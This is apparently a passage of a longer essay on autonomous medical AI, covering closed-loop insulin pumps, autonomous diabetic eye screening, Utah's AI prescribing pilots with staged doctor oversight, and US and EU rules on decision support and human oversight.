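People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and going without it can quickly lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can make someone lose consciousness within hours. Patients usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

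A closed-loop system links a wearable glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that sets the dose. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, explain how Control-IQ, a system from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, does this. The pump supplies background insulin at a rate programmed for each user. From recent glucose readings and the insulin already delivered, the program predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the supply:

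| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Also gives a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction dose is deliberately too small. The program works out how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Leaving aside insulin still active from earlier doses,

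correction dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) / (fall in glucose per unit of insulin).

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the forecast is 230. A full correction would be 2.4 units, but the pump gives 1.44, which should bring glucose down to 158. If glucose was really heading for 170, the reduced dose brings it to a harmless 98, while the full dose would have brought it to a dangerously low 50.

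If the pump loses the sensor's signal for 20 minutes, it goes back to the programmed rates until the signal returns. Users cannot change the glucose target or the program's assumption that a dose stays active for five hours, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by European and international diabetes societies.

### Trials of the whole loop

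In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The table includes HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months.

| Over six months | Closed loop (112 people) | Control (56 people) |
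|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 71% (61% before) | 59% (59% before) |
| Time in target range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 76% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| HbA1c at the end | 7.06% | 7.39% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment, people using the closed loop spent 11 percentage points more of their time in range than the control group, or 2.6 more hours a day. They also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. But the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin before a predicted low, as some pumps now do, so the advantage over those pumps may be smaller.

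Nobody in the trial had a severe low, meaning one in which the person needs someone else's help, but the trial was too small to show that the system prevents them. The closed-loop group contributed about 56 person-years, and with no events in that time the true rate could still be as high as 5 per 100 people a year, about the rate the same people had reported for the year before. Brown and colleagues discuss a 12-week trial of a different system in which time in range rose by 9.2 points, but the closed-loop group had five severe lows.

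The gain in time in range has held up in both trials and everyday use. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found an increase of 11.75 percentage points, with no significant change in daytime lows. Breton and Kovatchev studied 9,010 people in everyday use, whose median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6% and stayed there for a year. Their study had no control group, and most of the users were probably already comfortable with the technology.

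The evidence now extends to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* covered 319 adults for 13 weeks. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with the automated system and 0.3 without it, and time in range rose by 14 percentage points more with the system than without it, according to Liu's summary on the website JournalFeed. The FDA cleared the system for adults with type 2 diabetes in February 2025, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

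By October 2026, three automated insulin delivery systems had clearance for type 2 diabetes, and the FDA cleared a fourth, twiist, that month. On the clinician podcast *Diabetes Dialogue*, Bellini (2026) described automated delivery as becoming the standard approach for people who need insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) announced in June that its systems had received European approval for type 2 diabetes and for type 1 diabetes during pregnancy.

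### What users still have to do

Users of most current systems still have to tell the pump about meals and exercise (Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). Before eating, they enter the amount of carbohydrate and take a meal dose. The program cannot easily replace this step, because glucose from food reaches the blood faster than insulin delivered under the skin can act. Before exercise, which lowers glucose, a Control-IQ user can switch to a mode with a higher target range of about 140 to 160 mg/dL. Users also have to replace sensors and tubing and notice when something is wrong. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) summarises a commentary warning that the technology requires attentiveness and troubleshooting.

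In a small trial reported by Bellini, 24 adults used a new MiniMed program for three weeks with all meals announced and three weeks with none announced. Their glucose was in range 82.3% of the time with announcements and 73.8% without them, a loss of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL never exceeded 0.3%, so the program erred by letting glucose run high after unannounced meals, which is safer than letting it fall too low. The participants already had excellent control, and the program may do worse in other people.

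In another trial, 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis used a fully automated system that did not require them to report meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual treatment. One person had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, but the program was not running at the time.

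To count as fully closed-loop under a framework published in October 2026, a system must work without compulsory announcements, limit time with glucose below 54 mg/dL to less than 1%, and improve quality of life for people whose quality of life was poor at the start. None of the requirements Isaacs describes concerns forecast accuracy.

### Failures and recalls

A software error appeared in the middle of Brown's trial. It could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give an unneeded dose when delivery restarted. The researchers suspended the automation in March 2019, and 33 people used their pumps without it for up to four weeks, until an update arrived. No serious harm occurred. The 71% result includes the weeks without automation.

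Similar errors have reached the market. In February 2025, Tandem told users of a new software version to turn off the automation. After a gap in sensor data, the pump could misread the glucose trend and give too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 63 pumps. A second defect that year could trigger an unexpected correction dose, and that recall covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records. A faulty update can reach everyone who installs it, so it can harm more patients than one person's miscalculated dose.

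The largest numbers of injuries came from hardware. Some Omnipod 5 pumps had a small tear in the internal tubing, so insulin leaked inside the device, sometimes without an alarm. By April 2026 the maker had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The notice does not report how many of these people used a closed loop, and many people with such sensors choose their own doses. But a closed loop given a falsely low reading would withhold insulin, and a better forecasting program would not help, because every forecast starts from the sensor.

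Ketoacidosis is the clearest risk in the trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases among 519 young people in six trials, seven of them in the automated groups (rate ratio 2.24; 95% confidence interval, 1.13 to 4.42). A 2026 review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, attributes such cases to failed tubing or misuse rather than to the dosing program. Patients depend on the tubing as much as on the program, and a trial of the forecast alone would have missed these cases.

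### Why a forecast is enough to act on here

The forecast in a closed loop accounts for the insulin already delivered, and the program has a rough estimate of how far another unit will lower this user's glucose. The pneumonia and heart failure models had no such estimate of the treatment effect. Doctors have a century of experience with insulin, and users can measure their own response to it.

Mistakes also show up within minutes. If glucose does not fall as predicted, the sensor detects this and the pump can respond. The AI Clinician had no such rapid feedback. The pump cannot remove insulin, and a dose keeps working for hours, so an overdose is harder to correct than an underdose. Partial corrections and the hourly limit reduce this danger, and a user who feels their glucose dropping too low can eat something sugary.

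People's wishes differ less about insulin dosing than about cancer surgery or intensive care. Almost everyone with diabetes wants to avoid both very high and very low glucose. Some systems let users choose a higher target, and any user can switch the automation off.

An advisory version would also lose much of the benefit. If the pump asked for approval every five minutes, the user would face 288 requests a day, many of them during sleep. The largest gain in Brown's trial came at 5 a.m., when the median time in range was 89% with the closed loop and 62% without it.

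Without the trials, all of this would have remained an untested argument. The main outcomes in Brown's trial measured users' glucose, not the accuracy of the 30-minute forecast, so a bad forecast, a badly chosen limit or a careless user would all have counted against the system.

### Software that reads photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can become advanced before a person notices it, and doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find it in time. Medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination, but many people with diabetes never have one.

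In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor looking at the pictures. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should have another test in 12 months. The software does not choose or start treatment.

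The evidence for authorisation came from 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, led by Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, compared the software's results with those of an independent centre that graded more detailed photographs and scans. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of people, and its specificity was 90.7%. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, above the 85% minimum the researchers had set, but the confidence interval extended down to 81.8%.

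Nearly 24% of the people tested had the disease. Among 1,000 such people with readable photographs, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss 30, and refer 71 who did not need a referral. About 4% of those told to come back in a year would therefore already have the disease.

The FDA thus allowed software to act alone on evidence of accuracy, but that evidence was enough only because the consequences of the decision were already understood. The software detects existing damage, and earlier research had shown that treating advanced retinopathy saves sight. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, and a missed case usually means a year's delay in a disease that tends to progress slowly. If the software had instead ordered laser treatment for everyone it flagged, one in four of them would have had an unnecessary procedure, and the same accuracy would not have been nearly enough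 to justify letting it act alone.

Other systems have followed. One of them, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95.7% across 30,405 screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

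### From the examination to the specialist

Randomised trials have since tested whether the software changes what happens to patients. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports one of them, ACCESS, in which 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 either had an AI examination during a clinic visit or were referred to an eye specialist and told why it mattered. All 81 in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 in the second. The main advantage of the software is that it can examine patients on the spot, which also explains the 100% completion rate.

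The result was abnormal for 25 of the 81, and 16 of those (64%) went on to see an eye specialist. In the control group, 22%, or about 18 people, saw one. The numbers were roughly equal, but the AI had selected the patients who went in its group. If the control group had abnormal eyes at the same rate, only about 6 of the 18 who went had anything for the specialist to find. Some of the 25 abnormal results may have been false alarms, so the true difference was probably smaller than 16 against 6.

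Nine of the 25 did not see a specialist, even though they knew their result was abnormal. The trial also measured no outcomes after the specialist visit, so it does not show how many young people needed or received treatment.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh in which patients with a clear result from the AI could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Specialists completed about 40% more visits per hour on days with the AI. Where specialists are scarce, the time saved could go to patients who need treatment, but the trial measured productivity and not patients' sight.

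### The Thai clinics

An accurate system for reading eye photographs is of little use if the photographs are poor and the specialist is far away. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had matched specialists in earlier tests, but nurses in the clinics often took photographs in rooms that were not properly dark, and it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

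Patients with unreadable photographs had to see a specialist at another hospital, even if a nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. For many the journey was long and meant missing work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

When screening software rejects photographs, it can greatly increase referrals while finding few extra cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If it can read every photograph, it refers 180 people, of whom 90 have the disease. If it rejects the photographs of 200 people at random and refers them all, total referrals rise to 344, of whom 92 have the disease. Nearly twice as many people have to travel for the clinic to find two more cases. If the extra referrals lengthen the wait or make people doubt that the trip is worthwhile, fewer people with the disease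 may reach a specialist than if the software had read every photograph.

A later Thai study had better results. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested the Google system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. But specialists checked its readings, so the study did not test autonomy. The maker of LumineticsCore has developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that needs one picture per eye, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

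### Who answers for a wrong reading

The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract for the system's errors, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense here because a family doctor who never sees the photographs, and might not be able to interpret them, cannot catch a mistake. The maker of an advisory system can argue that the doctor who made the final decision is responsible.

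Liability gives the maker a reason to avoid missed cases, but one way to avoid them is to refer more people and reject more photographs. Patients and clinics bear the cost of those extra trips. The contract also does not help patients like the nine young people in ACCESS who had an abnormal result and saw no specialist, because the readings may have been correct. An agreement between a maker and a clinic would not by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic.

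Someone also has to discover the system's mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* objects that autonomous eye readers gain speed by giving up continual feedback from clinicians. If a specialist examines only the patients the software refers, the specialist will find the false alarms, but missed cases will go unnoticed at least until the next examination or until the patient's sight gets worse. A clinic could catch some of these cases sooner by sending a specialist a random sample of the photographs the software marked negative. An insulin pump's forecasts do not need this check, because the sensor soon shows whether they were right.

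### Glucose, eye examinations and health

No randomised trial has shown that either kind of system saves sight or lengthens life. The physician Sarah Post found the improvement in glucose in the type 2 diabetes trial impressive, but noted that the trial included no clinical outcomes.

For type 1 diabetes, the link between glucose and health is well established. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial reported in 1993 that people whose HbA1c was about two percentage points lower developed much less eye, kidney and nerve disease. The difference in Brown's trial was only a third of a point, so the long-term benefit is probably real but considerably smaller.

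The link between lower HbA1c and better health is less reliable in type 2 diabetes. In 2008, researchers stopped the ACCORD trial's intensive glucose treatment early because 5% of the patients receiving it had died, compared with 4% on standard treatment, even though the intensive group had lower HbA1c. That group also took more drugs and had severe low blood sugar more often. Automated pumps do not seem to cause severe lows, so they may well be safe. But a 13-week trial that measures HbA1c cannot establish that the pumps help people with type 2 diabetes live longer.

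*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites an estimate that systematic eye screening prevents 95% of vision loss, assuming patients go on to get treatment. If 5 in 1,000 people would otherwise lose their sight during a trial and the software halved that number, a direct test would need about 19,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Half of them would have to rely on ordinary referrals, which only 22% of the young people in ACCESS followed up.

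## AI prescribing in Utah and the rules on advice and action

Utah now lets AI systems prescribe some medicines in pilots that gradually reduce doctors' supervision. The state decides when to loosen supervision mainly by how often doctors agree with the software and whether anyone has been seriously harmed. Neither measure shows whether patients are healthier than they would have been with ordinary care.

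Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the licensing agency not to enforce such a rule against one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The office says an agreement is not an endorsement of the product.

### Renewals and acne creams

Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. Its software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the number of drugs as 192. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

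*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software searches a database of dispensed drugs for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it refers the patient to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

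Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its software issues new prescriptions. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription for a cream or other topical treatment from an approved list. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that a clinician handles anything stronger. No doctor has already diagnosed these patients or chosen a drug for them, so the software has more chances to be wrong than with a renewal. But the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

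Both companies start with full review by doctors and then loosen it. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives Nolla's stages as the company announced them:

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
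| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every side effect or referral to a doctor |
| Condition for moving on | Agreed benchmarks and the state's approval | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's approval |

In the first stage, the software only advises. From the second stage on, it is autonomous, because the patient can collect the medicine before any doctor has looked at the case. Every prescription still carries a doctor's name, but according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that doctor may have approved it directly or only through a protocol set for the software in advance.

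The change to Doctronic's first stage was an improvement. Under the original rule, doctors could have finished their advance review after an average of little more than one patient per drug, and some drugs might not have come up. The new rule could still leave some drugs with little review if its groups are the classes in the agreement's drug list. The cardiovascular class has more than 30 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about seven or eight per drug.

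### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that doctors review 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the following upper limits:

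| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Even after 500 acne patients without a serious error, the software could still be making 60 serious errors for every 10,000 patients. The true rate may be far lower, and doctors make serious errors too. But neither pilot has a comparison group, so the reviews cannot show whether the software makes more serious errors than doctors do.

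These limits are also too low if reviewers overlook errors, as radiologists often did when they believed a wrong rating came from an AI. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of serious errors of about 6%. Later patients may also differ from the first ones, who chose to try a new service. Doctronic plans to keep updating its software, so the version that prescribes alone may not be the version that doctors reviewed.

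The monthly samples are more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Over three months, the chance rises to about 79%. Nolla's doctors will also review every case with a side effect, which should help, but only if the patient notices the side effect and reports it.

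A group of 100 cases gives only a rough test of Nolla's requirement of 95% agreement. If doctors agree with the software in 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The reasons for the five disagreements also matter. A doctor might have preferred a slightly different cream in all five, or might have spotted that one of the patients did not have acne.

The absence of serious adverse events is the weakest evidence of the software's safety in the first stage, when doctors approve every prescription that patients receive. A good safety record at that stage reflects both the doctors and the software. Evidence about the software alone comes from how often doctors stopped a prescription and what would probably have happened if they had not.

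### Agreement and health

The reviews mostly test whether a decision looks right to a doctor, as the agreement studies of Watson for Oncology did. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drug has stopped working well. The software renews it, and the reviewing doctor approves after seeing the same answers from the patient. The case counts as an agreement even though the patient's blood pressure is still too high.

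Doctronic's evidence before the pilot had the same weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, none of them requests for prescription renewals, in which its software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive was one of the researchers. The software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the two named different illnesses but had matching treatment plans. Many minor illnesses call for the same care, but the researchers may also have used a loose standard for matching plans.

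Nolla checks on its patients every week and refers those who are not improving to a clinician. These check-ins will provide some information about outcomes, but they cannot show how much the prescriptions helped. Acne comes and goes, and people are most likely to sign up when it is bad, so many would improve without treatment. Topical treatments also take two or three months to work, but the first stage can end after four weeks.

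Trials of both services would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people with acne to Nolla's software or an ordinary online consultation, and after three months have their skin judged by someone who doesn't know which they received. For renewals, researchers could offer Doctronic to a random selection of patients and compare the share with enough medicine among those who were and weren't offered it. If that share would be 70% without the offer, a trial of about 2,500 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. That is twice the number of patients originally planned for Doctronic's first two stages.

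### The case for the pilots

Supporters start from the harm patients suffer when they cannot see a doctor. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on the Doctronic pilot cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and someone whose prescription runs out in the meantime may stop taking the drug.

The office also cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. The problem is large, but these figures don't measure how much of it faster renewals could solve. People also stop taking medicines because they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot afford them.

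A stronger argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little thought. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Software that asks every patient about side effects and interactions could be more thorough than either. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for people with melanoma.

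### Objections and replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, without which a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. In its *Letter to the Utah Department of Commerce*, the consumer group Public Citizen also asked the state to suspend AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.

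The state refused the next day. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), points out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later stages, in which the software prescribes without prior approval. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss new pilots.

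Critics also object that the software has too little information about the patient. A comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's system cannot. The office accepts much of this, and acknowledges in its memorandum that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease and that emergency doctors and pharmacists at least meet the patient.

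The office nevertheless decided not to require access to patients' health records, because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also reasoned that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who refuse why. But the list includes metformin, levothyroxine and several statins, and the same memorandum describes kidney, thyroid and liver tests as useful when doctors renew such drugs, so a health record would add more than the office suggests.

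The office proposed stricter rules for some riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software would ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. A doctor would also see the patient at about 90 days. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list, and has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines.

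Another weakness was that Doctronic accepted little responsibility for mistakes. Its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The office's later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm that the software's output causes.

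### Results so far

About three months after the Doctronic service opened, the office published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

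The pilot was still in its first stage, so this record does not show how the software would perform alone. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later stages. It had only favourable anecdotes, for example about service at night and in several languages. The software would therefore begin to prescribe alone before anyone knew whether the service helped patients. A trial during the first stage could measure some of the benefit, such as fewer missed doses, while doctors still approved every renewal.

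### American rules on decision support

Utah's agreements change only how the state applies its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately regulates medical software as a device, unless the software meets the conditions for an exemption that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, decision-support software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart recordings
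- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional
- let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software

The law thus separates advice from action based on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption. Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because a doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. Neither Utah system appears to fit the exemption once it prescribes on its own, and Nolla's also analyses photographs of the skin.

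The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and made it easier for companies to offer specific advice. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This removes an incentive to pad a good recommendation with poor alternatives, but a doctor who sees only one option may be less likely to think of another.

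A company whose software meets the conditions does not have to show the FDA that the software's advice is accurate or that it helps patients. The exemption relies on doctors to catch bad advice, which they often fail to do. If software counts as a device, the FDA requires evidence that it is safe and effective, but not necessarily a trial showing that it improves patients' health. Companies can often get clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA authorised the first autonomous eye-screening software mainly on evidence of its accuracy.

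### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Makers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

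Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but it does require oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy. An arrangement like the third stage in Utah, in which doctors check a sample and can stop the software, might therefore satisfy it. The article also sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors the overseers must catch, so a hospital could give a doctor every power on the list and the doctor could still accept most of the system's bad advice.

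These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act, they were to start on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but neither that requirement nor Article 14 requires proof that patients do better. The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation does require makers to provide evidence of clinical benefit. It defines benefit broadly, to include better diagnosis or patient management, so a maker can often meet the requirement without a randomised trial of health outcomes.
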